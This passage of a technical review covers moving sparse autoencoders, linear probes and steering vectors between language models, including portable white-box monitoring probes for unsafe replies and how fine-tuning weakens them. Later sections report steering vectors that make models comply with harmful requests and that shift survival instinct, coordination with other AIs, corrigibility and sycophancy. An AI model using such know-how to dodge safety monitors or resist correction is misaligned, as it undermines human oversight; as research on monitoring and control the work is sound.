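Here $f$ holds the feature activations, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstructed hidden state, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear step that sets most activations to zero. To use the autoencoder on the large model, first map the large model's state down by putting $yP_\downarrow+b_\downarrow$ in place of $x$. Then map the output back up:

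$$f=\sigma\bigl(y\,P_\downarrow W_e+b_\downarrow W_e+b_e\bigr),\qquad \hat{y}=f\,W_dP_\uparrow+b_dP_\uparrow+b_\uparrow$$

The result is a sparse autoencoder for the large model. Its encoder matrix is $P_\downarrow W_e$ and its decoder matrix is $W_dP_\uparrow$, so researchers can compute its weights once and discard the maps. The nonlinear step stays the same because one map is applied before the encoder and the other after the decoder.

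The new matrices are the right size for the large model but have limited rank. For Gemma, $P_\downarrow$ maps the 9B model's 3,584-dimensional state to 2,304 dimensions, so the state can change in at least 1,280 independent directions without affecting any feature. The decoder directions likewise span at most 2,304 dimensions of the larger space, however many entries the dictionary has.

The next table shows how well the autoencoders work on the small model and, without further training, on the large one. Added loss is how much the model's next-token loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the real hidden state.

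| Pair | Unexplained variance, small | Unexplained variance, large | Added loss, small | Added loss, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M to 160M | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

For Gemma, unexplained variance doubles from 0.21 to 0.42. For Pythia, an added loss of 2.16 would multiply perplexity by almost nine.

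Chen and colleagues offer the limited rank as a partial explanation. The round trip from large to small and back is a rough check, because it has the same limit but no autoencoder in the middle. It adds only 0.15 to the loss for Pythia and 0.04 for GPT-2, so rank explains little of the damage there. More likely, the mapped states differ from the small model's own states, which are the ones the autoencoder learned to reconstruct. For Gemma, the round trip adds 0.30 and the original autoencoder adds 0.50, which together nearly account for the 0.85. (The two losses needn't add up exactly.)

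Autoencoders transfer much better between models of the same size. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) applied an autoencoder trained on one Pythia 70M model to copies trained from different random starts. Without correction, it did worse at most layers than predicting the average state, but after a rotation it explained 85–99% of the variance. The rotations were as far from the identity as random rotations would be, so the copies hold similar information in unrelated bases. Different random starts thus seem to matter less than the difference between 70M and 160M parameters, although the two studies used different autoencoders and layers.

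### A head start for training

Even a poor autoencoder can be a useful starting point for further training. When Chen and colleagues trained autoencoders for Pythia 160M, those that started from the mapped weights reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than those that started from random weights. Fitting the maps took only about 1% as much computation as training the autoencoder.

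Starting from the small autoencoder saves computation only if researchers already have it or want dictionaries for both sizes. Training it took about $8\times10^{16}$ operations, compared with $12\times10^{16}$ for the larger one, so skipping half of the larger run would save only $6\times10^{16}$. These figures leave out the computation needed to run the language models to collect hidden states.

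The benefit of starting from mapped weights may shrink in longer training runs. Chen and colleagues fitted curves in which error falls as computation to the power −0.16 when training starts from random weights and −0.14 when it starts from mapped weights, so the two curves slowly converge.

### Probes and features through the map

A linear probe is simpler to move. If the small model's probe computes $w\cdot x+c$, replacing $x$ with the mapped state gives

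$$w\cdot(yP_\downarrow+b_\downarrow)+c=(wP_\downarrow^\top)\cdot y+c'$$

where $c'$ is a new constant. The result is a linear probe on the large model that needed no labelled examples from it. Chen and colleagues tested such probes from Pythia 70M on 160M with eight datasets. Besides ordinary probes, they tried sparse ones that read only 1 to 50 dictionary features, chosen for the largest difference in average activation between the two classes.

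Without retraining, the sparse probes beat probes on random features on most datasets, but they did poorly at recognising programming languages and human languages. Retraining the probe on the same mapped features brought accuracy close to that achieved with a dictionary trained on the larger model. The features evidently still contained the information about language, but their activations had shifted enough that the old weights or cut-off no longer worked well.

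To find out which features carry over well, Chen and colleagues scored each feature on every token by multiplying its activation by its direct effect on the logit of the actual next token. They correlated these scores between the small model and the large one. They also had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classed features that were active in every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, as structural and the rest as semantic.

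In GPT-2, structural features carried over fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to carry over either very well or very badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use much of their extra width for increasingly specific meanings. Some of the split could be noise, because correlations are less reliable for features that are rarely active.

A few features also kept their function. Two "entropy features" in GPT-2 small point mostly in directions that the output matrix maps nearly to zero, which lets a model adjust its confidence without favouring particular words. They still pointed mostly in such directions after being mapped to GPT-2 medium. Another feature directs an attention head to the start of the text, which effectively switches the head off, and it did the same to a head in the larger model. Its role wasn't exactly the same, though, because it also had the opposite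 effect on a different head.

### Dictionaries have no common order

Bello and colleagues fitted a matrix between two Gemma 2 dictionaries, matching entries by number, and the remaining error was about 114, which is chance level if every entry has length 1. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), who released both dictionaries in *Gemma Scope*, report resetting every entry to length 1 after each training step.

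Bello and colleagues call the error small because it is spread over 38 million numbers. The error is about 0.019 per number, but the numbers themselves are typically only about 0.021. The random matrices they used for comparison probably contained much larger numbers. If those numbers had a standard deviation of 1, a common default, their size alone would make the error about 5,400.

Shuffling the 9B dictionary's entries and fitting again would give a better baseline, but no baseline would fix the test. A single matrix might turn the 9B dictionary exactly into the 2B dictionary, except that the two list their entries in different orders. Least squares would then pair the wrong entries and again do no better than chance. A perfect match and no match can therefore give the same result, so the result isn't evidence against the hypothesis either.

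Son and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing entries that were active on the same text. Even then, the dictionaries may not contain the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of 131,000 entries on the same layer of Llama 3 8B from different random starts, and only 30% of the features recurred. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the recurring features account for most of the reconstruction. In their account, the other features divide up a common set of dimensions differently in each run, so two dictionaries can describe the same space with different entries.

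*SharedSAE* (2026) solves the ordering problem by training one dictionary for four models at once, so that entry 500 has the same role in each. The median correlation between an entry's activity in different models was about 0.9, compared with 0.44 for the best matches between separately trained dictionaries. Some of that gain comes from training the entries to agree. The entries' directions can still differ between models, but they agreed moderately and more than chance would predict, with an SVCCA score of 0.34 compared with 0.17 after shuffling.

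In a separate experiment, Bello and colleagues fitted maps from Gemma 2 2B to the hidden states of the 9B model. A map from the 2B dictionary's feature activations had a validation loss of 5.44, compared with 5.94 for a map from the 2B model's hidden states. The dictionary's nonlinear encoder may recover features that a linear map can't separate, or the first map may have fit better only because it had 16,384 inputs rather than 2,304. Both maps connected layer 20 to layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the 2B model but only 48% of the way through the 9B. Chen and colleagues paired layer 20 of the 2B model with layer 33 of the 9B.

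### Similar states from different weights

Yenugula's figure of 84% for the linear map from Pythia 1.4B to 410M is an average over layers, with the map fitted on 8,000 passages and tested on 2,000 others. The 1.4B model had a CKA score of 0.90 with the trained 410M model but only 0.06 with an untrained one, so architecture alone can explain little of the match. In some other studies, untrained models also scored high.

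The same approach largely fails for weights. Yenugula looked for a pair of matrices that would convert all 24 of the larger model's weight matrices of a given type, such as those that compute attention queries, into the smaller model's. Even pairs fitted using the smaller model's weights had a relative error of 0.66 to 0.80, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting zero. Yenugula concludes that at most about 30% of the variance is explainable, although errors of that size would normally imply 35–57%. Small networks trained to predict the remaining error in 18 layers did no better on the other six than predicting zero.

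The weights match so poorly partly because each layer can order its feed-forward neurons differently without changing what it adds to the residual stream. A single conversion shared by all 24 layers can't undo a different ordering in each one.

Yenugula also built a 410M-sized model by applying linear maps to the 1.4B model's weights. The best version had a perplexity of about 12,300 before any further training, compared with 15.6 for the real Pythia 410M. The maps mix coordinates, but many steps inside a transformer treat coordinates separately. For example, a simplified layer that sets negative numbers to zero turns $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$, and replacing the two numbers with their sum and difference then gives $(1,1)$. Mixing first gives $(0,2)$, which the layer leaves unchanged. Because the order changes the result, a map that works on hidden states doesn't give a valid conversion of the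 weights that produce them.

Copying selected coordinates whole avoids this mixing. The copied model started at a similar perplexity, about 11,500, but reached 356 after training on 30 million tokens, compared with 1,055 for the mixed one. Yenugula's improved version of copying averaged 85. After a billion tokens it reached 40, compared with 57 for a model trained from scratch on the same amount of text. The inherited weights still helped, but by a much smaller factor.

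## Using a trained probe on another size or another task

To move a probe from Pythia 70M to Pythia 160M, researchers first had to fit a map of about 390,000 numbers, and every new pair of models needs its own map. Anchor coordinates avoid this fitting. Researchers choose a few hundred reference texts, called anchors, and run them through every model. They then describe each new text by the angles between its hidden state and the anchors' hidden states. Each angle compares two states from the same model, so models of any width produce one number per anchor, in the same order.

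With anchors $a_1$ to $a_k$, the coordinates of a text $x$ are

$$r(x)=\bigl(\theta(h(x),h(a_1)),\,\dots,\,\theta(h(x),h(a_k))\bigr),\qquad \theta(u,v)=\arccos\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

A probe trained on these $k$ numbers in one model can take the $k$ numbers from any other model as input.

### Three anchors and two models

Suppose the anchors are a favourable review, a review that only describes the packaging, and an unfavourable review, and that hidden states have two numbers in the small model and three in the large one. A new review has the hidden state $(1,1)$ in the small model and $(1,3,3)$ in the large one. The last two columns give the new review's angle to each anchor.

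| Anchor | State in small model | State in large model | Angle in small model | Angle in large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | (1, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | 45° | 46.5° |
| Packaging | (0, 1) | (0, 0, 2) | 45° | 46.5° |
| Unfavourable | (−1, 0) | (0, −2, 0) | 135° | 133.5° |

Suppose a probe trained on the small model subtracts the angle to the favourable anchor from the angle to the unfavourable one. It scores the new review 90 in the small model and 87 in the large one. It therefore classes the review as favourable in both, without anyone having to work out which coordinates of the two models correspond.

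Rotating a model's hidden states, or scaling them all equally, leaves the angles unchanged. Adding a constant vector to every state changes the angles, although an affine map could correct for that. The angles also lose some information. The anchors don't differ along the large model's first coordinate, so a review at $(-1,3,3)$ would have the same angles as one at $(1,3,3)$, and no anchored probe could distinguish them.

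### How much of a probe's performance survives

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) tested this method on instruction-tuned models from several developers. Their main pool contains Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, and Qwen3 4B. To avoid matching layers between models, they joined the hidden states of all layers end to end before computing the angles. For Llama 3.1 8B, the method reduces 131,072 numbers to 300 angles. They did not rescale the layers first, so the layers whose hidden states have the largest norms affect the angles most.

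On SciQ, MMLU and TruthfulQA questions with two or four options, one probe predicted the option the model was about to choose and another predicted the correct option, both from the state at the end of the prompt. For safety, probes predicted whether Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, would label the probed model's reply unsafe. For mathematics, probes predicted whether a solution's final answer would be correct, using only its first 128 tokens. The maths test used a separate pool of models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 3 12B).

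The table gives AUROCs averaged over target models. For "Chosen source", Bakker and Louizos took the probe that worked best across the other source models, without using any labels from the target.

| Task | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored, average source | Anchored, chosen source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, correct option of two | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
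| MMLU, correct option of two | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| TruthfulQA, correct option of two | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe replies, BeaverTails prompts | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe replies, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| Maths solutions | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

Bakker and Louizos measure the share of above-chance performance that a transferred probe keeps:

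$$\frac{\text{AUROC after transfer}-0.5}{\text{AUROC on the same model}-0.5}$$

With the chosen source, this share is 99% for the model's own choice, 91% for the correct option, 88% for maths and 85% for safety.

Probes need the anchors to transfer between models. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have the same width and number of layers, so an ordinary probe trained on one can be applied to the other without conversion. Such probes averaged 0.48 on the multiple-choice tasks, compared with 0.94 for anchored probes.

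AUROC overstates how well the transferred safety probes would work as alarms. When BeaverTails probes are set to wrongly flag 10% of safe replies, an anchored probe trained on the model it is tested on catches 82% of unsafe replies, and a transferred probe catches about 64%.

Small neural networks used as probes transferred badly at first, with AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.63 on the two safety datasets. Rescaling the angles with the target model's own anchors, which needs no labels, raised these to 0.77 and 0.78. Rescaling made little difference to linear probes. This may be partly because adding a constant to an angle shifts all of a linear probe's scores equally, which preserves their order, but can change the order of a nonlinear probe's scores.

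### The correct answer or the chosen letter

Like other probes for the correct option, these may mostly detect the model's own choice. With two balanced options, a probe that detected only this choice would have an AUROC equal to the model's accuracy. The six models averaged 95.8% accuracy on SciQ, 87.4% on MMLU and 68.8% on TruthfulQA, and the transferred probes' AUROCs are also highest on SciQ and lowest on TruthfulQA. The AUROCs are higher than the accuracies, but this could be because models tend to be more confident when they are right. Comparing the probes with the models' own scores for each answer letter would show whether the probes add any information.

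Across 36 combinations of model and question set, the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and how well other models' probes worked on it was 0.976. Transfer was worst for Llama 3.2 3B on the two-option TruthfulQA questions, where the model answered only 55.8% correctly and probes from the other models averaged 0.46, slightly below chance. A probe trained on Llama 3.2 3B itself still did well. Bakker and Louizos take this as evidence that the model holds information that the transferred probes miss, but its own probe could also have learned regularities of the benchmark.

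### From 1B to 70B parameters

Bakker and Louizos tested probes across three model sizes, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, using up to 10,000 two-option questions from all MMLU subjects. The probes predicted the correct option.

| Probe trained on | Tested on 1B | Tested on 8B | Tested on 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| 8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| 70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

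The 1B model's probe does far better on the 70B model than on the 1B model itself, and almost as well as the 70B model's own probe. This could happen if the probe detects which letter the model chose. For example, if the 1B model answers 60% of questions correctly and the 70B model answers 90%, the 1B model's choice matches the probe's training labels, which are all correct, only 60% of the time. The choice may still be the best available predictor of the correct answer, so training finds the direction that represents it. That direction gives an AUROC of about 0.6 on the 1B model and about 0.9 on the 70B model, because the 70B model chooses correctly more often.

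This account explains the reverse direction less well. A 70B probe for the chosen letter should score about 0.6 on the 1B model, but it scored 0.505. Bakker and Louizos suggest that probes from larger models rely on richer distinctions that the 1B model lacks or encodes differently. The 1B model may also be close to guessing on these questions, in which case its own probe's score of 0.682 must come from something other than the model's choice.

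The asymmetry also agrees with the theory of shared features, in which a large model keeps most of what a small one keeps.

Distillation could have helped the probes transfer, because both larger models were teachers of the 1B model, but it doesn't seem to be necessary. Meta pretrained the 8B model on text rather than distilling it, and its probe scores 0.953 on the 70B model, slightly more than the 1B model's probe. Probes also transferred well on MMLU between Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Repeating the test on Qwen2.5, whose sizes have no known distillation step between them, would test this more cleanly.

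The method saves less in practice than one might expect from these scores. The correct option on an MMLU question is the same for every model, so the labels used to train a probe on the 1B model could also be used to train one on the 70B model, though this would require running the larger model on more questions. The method saves more when labels depend on what each model writes, as they do for safety and maths, but Bakker and Louizos tested the 1B and 70B models only on MMLU.

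### What a classifier could get from the text alone

Bakker and Louizos's appendices list no control classifier that sees only the text. For SciQ and MMLU, a classifier that counts words should get an AUROC of about 0.5, because the researchers shuffled the option letters and no word reveals where the right option is. A classifier that compared the options, for example by length or by overlap with the question, could do better.

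The size test limits how much of the probes' performance simple text cues could explain. The correct options don't depend on the model, so a classifier that used only the text would score the same whichever model was the target. The anchored probes scored from 0.505 to 0.960 on the same questions. The 1B model's hidden states presumably reflect simple cues such as length, yet its own probe reached only 0.682, so these cues can't explain a score of 0.948 on the 70B model. SciQ has no comparable test because every model in the pool was good at it.

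The maths result is more open to doubt, because a simple word-based classifier might transfer between models about as well as the anchored probe did. Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted whether two Qwen2.5-Math models would solve problems from MATH, the collection that Bakker and Louizos also used. A classifier given only the words of the problem had AUROCs of 0.76–0.77, compared with about 0.84 for a probe on the hidden states. Bakker and Louizos's transferred probes reached 0.780, though the comparison is rough because the studies used different models. On a small set of harder competition problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues' word-based classifier predicted the 7B model's success better than their probe did, with an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.77.

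### Other failures and the role of model family

Maths probes trained on other models failed on GPT-OSS 20B, a model outside the original pool, scoring between 0.52 and 0.53. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached 0.79. GPT-OSS is the only model in the maths test that sends each token through a few of many expert subnetworks, which Bakker and Louizos mention as a possible cause. Another possible cause is that GPT-OSS is a reasoning model, so its first 128 tokens may be exploratory thoughts, while the other models have already begun a solution by that point. The failure was specific to the maths task, since probes for the correct option averaged 0.944 on GPT-OSS.

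Safety probes gave mixed results on new models. On Toxic-chat prompts, they scored 0.876 for OLMo 3 7B, 0.726 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.669 for GPT-OSS. The BeaverTails scores were lower, but only 1–5% of the replies were unsafe, or 2 to 10 in a test set of 200.

Within the original pool, safety probes transferred slightly better between models of the same family (0.849 on average) than between models of different families (0.808). Only four of the 30 pairings are within a family, and most of the difference comes from Mistral 7B, which was by far the worst source, at 0.664, and is the only model of its family in the pool. Without the pairings in which it is the source, the different-family average rises to about 0.842. Similarity in size made no difference to transfer.

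Models from the same family did arrange their anchors more similarly than models from different families. Bakker and Louizos hid the identities of 600 anchors and tried to match them between two models using only the distances between anchors. On the two safety datasets, they correctly matched 21% and 47% of anchors within families and 10% and 5% across families, compared with 0.16% expected by chance. But agreement between two models' anchor distances barely predicted how well a probe would transfer between them, with a rank correlation of 0.15.

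A probe can also become less reliable when developers fine-tune the model it monitors. After Bakker and Louizos trained Qwen2.5 3B and 7B to refuse unsafe requests, the AUROC of ordinary probes fell by 0.05 to 0.10. The AUROC of anchored probes fell by 0.03 to 0.04 on the 3B model and by at most 0.012 on the 7B. However, the anchored probes combined six layers, while each ordinary probe used one. On the 7B model, single-layer anchored probes mostly did worse than ordinary ones, so much of the benefit probably comes from combining layers.

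### Changing the questions

A probe may fail on a new task even when the model stays the same, because it may depend on the wording, topic or format of its training examples. Bakker and Louizos tested this by training probes on one dataset and using them on a related one.

| Trained on → tested on | Ordinary, same model | Anchored, same model | Anchored, different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ → MMLU | 0.952 | 0.963 | 0.961 |
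| TruthfulQA → SciQ | 0.749 | 0.880 | 0.826 |
| SciQ → TruthfulQA | 0.732 | 0.740 | 0.743 |
| BeaverTails → Toxic-chat | 0.727 | 0.702 | 0.651 |
| Toxic-chat → BeaverTails | 0.839 | 0.855 | 0.796 |
| MATH → GSM8K | 0.630 | 0.753 | 0.705 |

On the maths problems, moving an anchored probe to both a new model and a new dataset worked better than moving an ordinary probe to the new dataset alone. Transfer between SciQ and MMLU was almost perfect, but answers to both are letters in the same format, so a probe that detects the chosen letter would work on both. A better test would keep the questions and change the answer format, for instance by having the model write out the answer instead of its letter.

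Poor coverage by the anchors is unlikely to be the main cause of the weak transfer from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat. Bakker and Louizos link the two because Toxic-chat conversations lie further from their nearest BeaverTails anchor than BeaverTails conversations do from their nearest Toxic-chat anchor, but the average angles differ by only one degree (69° and 68°). Mixing anchors from both datasets, in a variant of the method, also did not raise the average AUROC.

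### Predicting what a model knows

A model's representation of its own limits might carry over between subjects better than its representation of any one subject. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained a classifier on science questions from ARC to predict whether Qwen 14B would answer a question correctly, then tested it on five other datasets. Each test item in SciQ is a question with a proposed answer that the model has to judge as correct or incorrect.

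| Test set | Subject | AUROC, trained on the same set | AUROC, trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science | 0.921 | 0.893 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 0.851 | 0.790 |
| CosmosQA | Common sense in stories | 0.880 | 0.799 |
| Winogrande | Resolving ambiguous references | 0.734 | 0.636 |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 0.693 | 0.477 |

The classifier keeps 93% of its above-chance performance on SciQ, 58% on Winogrande and none on the word problems. Transfer thus declines as the questions become less like ARC, and knowing facts seems only weakly related to the ability to carry out a calculation.

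Even the SciQ result may not measure self-knowledge. Lang and colleagues give six example scores, of which the three high ones are for correct answers, such as "cancer" for the disease that follows when cells divide without control, and the three low ones are for near misses, such as "acid snow". If the model makes most of its mistakes by accepting near misses, a classifier that only recognised correct answers would also predict success well. Lang and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole model along with the classifier, so the result doesn't show that the hidden states contained the signal before fine-tuning.

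Probes on frozen models also transfer poorly between factual questions and calculation. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 4 Mini to predict whether a model's own answer was correct, using seven datasets. The probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions but mostly failed between these and biology or maths. Training a probe on all the datasets except the one being tested didn't solve the problem.

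Azizian and colleagues conclude that different tasks have nearly perpendicular directions for correctness, because the cosine similarity between most pairs of probes was below 0.5. That threshold is loose, since two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Even a value of 0.3 or 0.4 would indicate considerable overlap. The failed transfers are better evidence than the cosine similarities, which explained only about a third of the variation in how much AUROC was lost.

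Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the same limit in probes trained on trivia questions, which carried over to other factual questions but did poorly on the word problems in GSM8K. When a model answered "I don't know", the probe usually predicted a low chance of success.

### Truth across topics at different sizes

Transfer between topics seems to improve with model size for simple true and false statements. Early evidence comes from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which studied Llama 2 models with 7B, 13B and 70B parameters. The statements were about where cities are, what Spanish words mean and which of two numbers is larger, and some had the word "not" added. Probes trained on one topic worked better on others in the larger models. In the 13B and 70B models, for example, a probe trained only on number comparisons classified over 95% of the Spanish translations correctly.

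The arrangement of the statements also differed between the models. In the 7B model, number comparisons clustered by surface details, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons. In the 70B model, the direction was the same for both kinds of comparison.

Marks and Tegmark attribute opposite directions to features that only sometimes agree with truth. A model might represent how closely two things, such as Lima and Peru, are associated. The association is close in both the true statement "Lima is in Peru" and the false statement "Lima is not in Peru", so a probe that relies on it gets negated statements backwards. They suggest that larger models also represent truth more abstractly. Plausibility alone can't explain the results, because the 70B model gave true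 negated statements lower probabilities than false ones.

They also shifted hidden states along the probes' directions to test whether this changed the model's true/false judgments of Spanish translations. An effect of 0 means no change and 1 means a complete reversal. For false and true statements respectively, the difference-of-means direction from number comparisons had effects of 0.26 and 0.53 in the 13B model and 0.66 and 1.03 in the 70B. The effects of the direction from city statements fell from 0.77 to 0.58 for false statements and slightly, from 0.90 to 0.89, for true ones. Whether the effect grows with model size therefore depends on the topic the direction comes from.

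*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test of negation on newer models. Probes were trained on ordinary statements about six topics and tested on negated versions of the same statements. They did better than chance on no topics in Llama 2 7B, four in both Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five in Llama 3.1 70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned 70B. Llama 3.1 8B did as well as the older Llama 2 13B, so training matters as well as size. Beating chance is an easy standard, since an AUROC of 0.51 would meet it.

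The choice of layer could account for part of the trend. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that a probe trained on simple facts classified them almost perfectly from layer 4, but misclassified nearly all negated statements between layers 4 and 10. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar progression across the layers of the 13B model, where the directions for city statements and their negations were first opposite, then perpendicular, then aligned. A small model might therefore reach the same stage as a large one, but at a later layer. Bao and colleagues tested only one layer per model, and for Llama 2 7B their method of choosing the layer found a clear peak for only one of the six topics.

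Statements may also be an unusually easy case for transfer. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes transferred well among five types of truth. But a probe trained on one kind of lying, in which the usual expectation of honesty is inverted, scored 0.28 on those five types, well below chance. A probe trained on all the data worked on every type, so a common direction existed even where training on a single type had not found it. Instruction tuning can also weaken transfer. Probes transferred between ordinary truth and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) much better in base models than in chat models.

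For Llama 3.1 8B, Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on plain statements also worked on SciQ and MMLU answers, and on MMLU they beat probes trained on MMLU itself. They did not try this on any other size. Azizian and colleagues used models with roughly 4B to 8B parameters, and Lang and colleagues trained their classifier on a single 14B model. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested models up to 70B, and transfer from trivia to maths was still weak. So far there is no sign that using a larger model helps a probe trained on knowledge questions work on calculation.

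## Steering a large model with a small model's directions

Steering is a stricter test of transfer than probing, because a probe may detect information that the model never uses. Researchers take a direction from the small model and add it to the large model's hidden states, where it changes the text only if the later layers use it. Adding any large enough vector will change the text, though, so a good experiment compares the transferred vector with one found in the large model itself and with a random vector of the same length.

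The best direction for detecting a property is not always the best one for changing it. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared probes with the plain difference of means in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They set the steering strengths so that every direction disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally. The best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference of means. But the best truthfulness probe moved the models' answers only 21–64% as far as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well.

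### From paired examples to a mapped vector

The usual recipe needs a set of prompts $D_+$ that show a behaviour and a set $D_-$ that don't. Bello and colleagues take the hidden state $h(x)$ at each prompt's last token and compute

$$v=\frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x\in D_+}h(x)-\frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x\in D_-}h(x),\qquad h'=h+\alpha\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The second formula applies at every token as the model generates text. A larger $\alpha$ steers more strongly toward the behaviour, and a negative $\alpha$ steers away from it.

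An affine map $h\mapsto hP+b$ takes states of the small model to states of a larger one. The steering direction $v$ is a difference between two states, so the constant $b$ cancels and $v$ maps to $vP$. Suppose a favourable review has the state $(3,1)$ in the small model and an unfavourable one has $(1,1)$, so $v=(2,0)$. If the map turns $(x,y)$ into $(x,\,y+5,\,x)$, the two states become $(3,6,3)$ and $(1,6,1)$, and their difference is $(2,0,2)$. Adding $b$ to $vP$ would give $(2,5,2)$, which is about 60 degrees from the correct direction.

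Chen and colleagues leave out the constant, as do Sadeghi and Becker. Bello and colleagues include it in their formula, which may have made their transferred vectors less accurate.

### Gemma 2 2B to 9B

Bello and colleagues fitted their maps on general text and tested several kinds of steering. They picked entries for capital letters, dogs and French from a sparse autoencoder dictionary for the 2B model and used them to steer the 9B model. Steering worked better with a map from the dictionary's feature activations than with a map from the 2B model's hidden states.

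Bello and colleagues also computed a vector from 128 ordinary requests and 128 harmful ones. Adding it makes a chat model more likely to answer a harmful request as if it were ordinary. GPT-4.1 rated 15 responses at each steering strength as harmful or harmless, and the 2B model's vector had about the same effect on the 9B model as the 9B's own vector. Damage to the model is unlikely to explain the effect, because garbled text would probably count as harmless. But 15 responses is a small sample, and they had first searched for layers where steering worked in both models.

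Their broadest test used multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour. They steered the 9B model once with its own vector and once with the transferred one, and each time measured the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. The two sets of scores correlated highly on most tasks. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both runs start from the same unsteered scores and would correlate perfectly at $\alpha=0$. The changes from those unsteered scores would be more informative.

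Bello and colleagues also mention a concurrent study that found mixed or negative results for affine maps.

### Eleven concepts in three chat models

In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) moved vectors among Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their eleven concepts include happiness, fear, refusal, sycophancy and corrigibility (willingness to let people change the model's goals). For seven of them, the score is the probability the model assigns to the answer that shows the behaviour. The table shows five of these seven for Llama 2.

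| Concept | No steering | Llama 2's own vector | Qwen2's vector, map from the same concept | Qwen2's vector, map from another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 30.1% | 75.2% | 73.1% | 79.0% |
| Corrigibility | 63.8% | 91.2% | 91.4% | 73.6% |
| Survival instinct | 33.9% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 61.1% |
| Refusal | 74.2% | 88.7% | 88.6% | 81.8% |
| Sycophancy | 69.2% | 70.1% | 70.0% | 73.4% |

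When Huang and colleagues fitted maps to the same texts that define a concept, the transferred vectors matched Llama 2's own almost exactly. If a linear probe can separate the two sets of texts in the source model, a least-squares map can take the probe's direction to the target's own difference of means, so the mapped vector will be close to the target's own vector even if the two models share nothing else.

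Maps from another concept are a fairer test than maps from the same concept, and much of the steering effect remains with them. Without steering, 0–4% of the models' outputs were harmful. Transferred harmfulness vectors raised this to 88–98% with maps from the same concept and to 32–94%, with an average of 51%, with maps from another. On the seven multiple-choice concepts, vectors transferred with maps from another concept beat the unsteered model in 38 of 42 cases. This fell to 26 of 42 when GPT-4o mini scored the models' free-text answers for the same concepts. A vector can evidently shift the probabilities of two fixed answers without much changing what a model writes.

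As a control, Huang and colleagues replaced the map with a random matrix, which left most scores near 50%. The matrix norms they report imply entries with a standard deviation of about 1, which would make a mapped vector about 60 times longer than the original. Adding a vector that long could reduce any model to guessing, whatever the vector's direction. A better control is to use Llama 3.1's vectors on Llama 2 without a map, which is possible because the two models have the same width. Doing so lowered corrigibility from 63.8% to 56.0%.

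The study also mapped a harmfulness vector from Qwen2 0.5B into Qwen2 7B. Steering with this vector made at most 54% of outputs harmful in the 0.5B model and up to 86% in the 7B model. Perhaps the small model has a good direction but can't use it well. However, the map again came from the concept's own texts, so the result may show little more than the 0.5B model's ability to tell harmful text from harmless text.

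### A map fitted to token tables

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a matrix that turned the small model's token vectors into the large model's, without running either model on any text. They fitted it to the vectors for 100,000 tokens in each model's output matrix, then applied it to steering vectors from the middle layers.

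When vectors for seven behaviours were moved from Llama 3 1B and 3B to the 8B model, the probability of the behaviour in most cases changed with steering strength much as it did with the 8B model's own vector. Toxicity vectors were also subtracted in GPT-2 models of four sizes while the models completed 1,199 prompts known to elicit toxic text. Transferred vectors mostly lowered toxicity about as much as each model's own.

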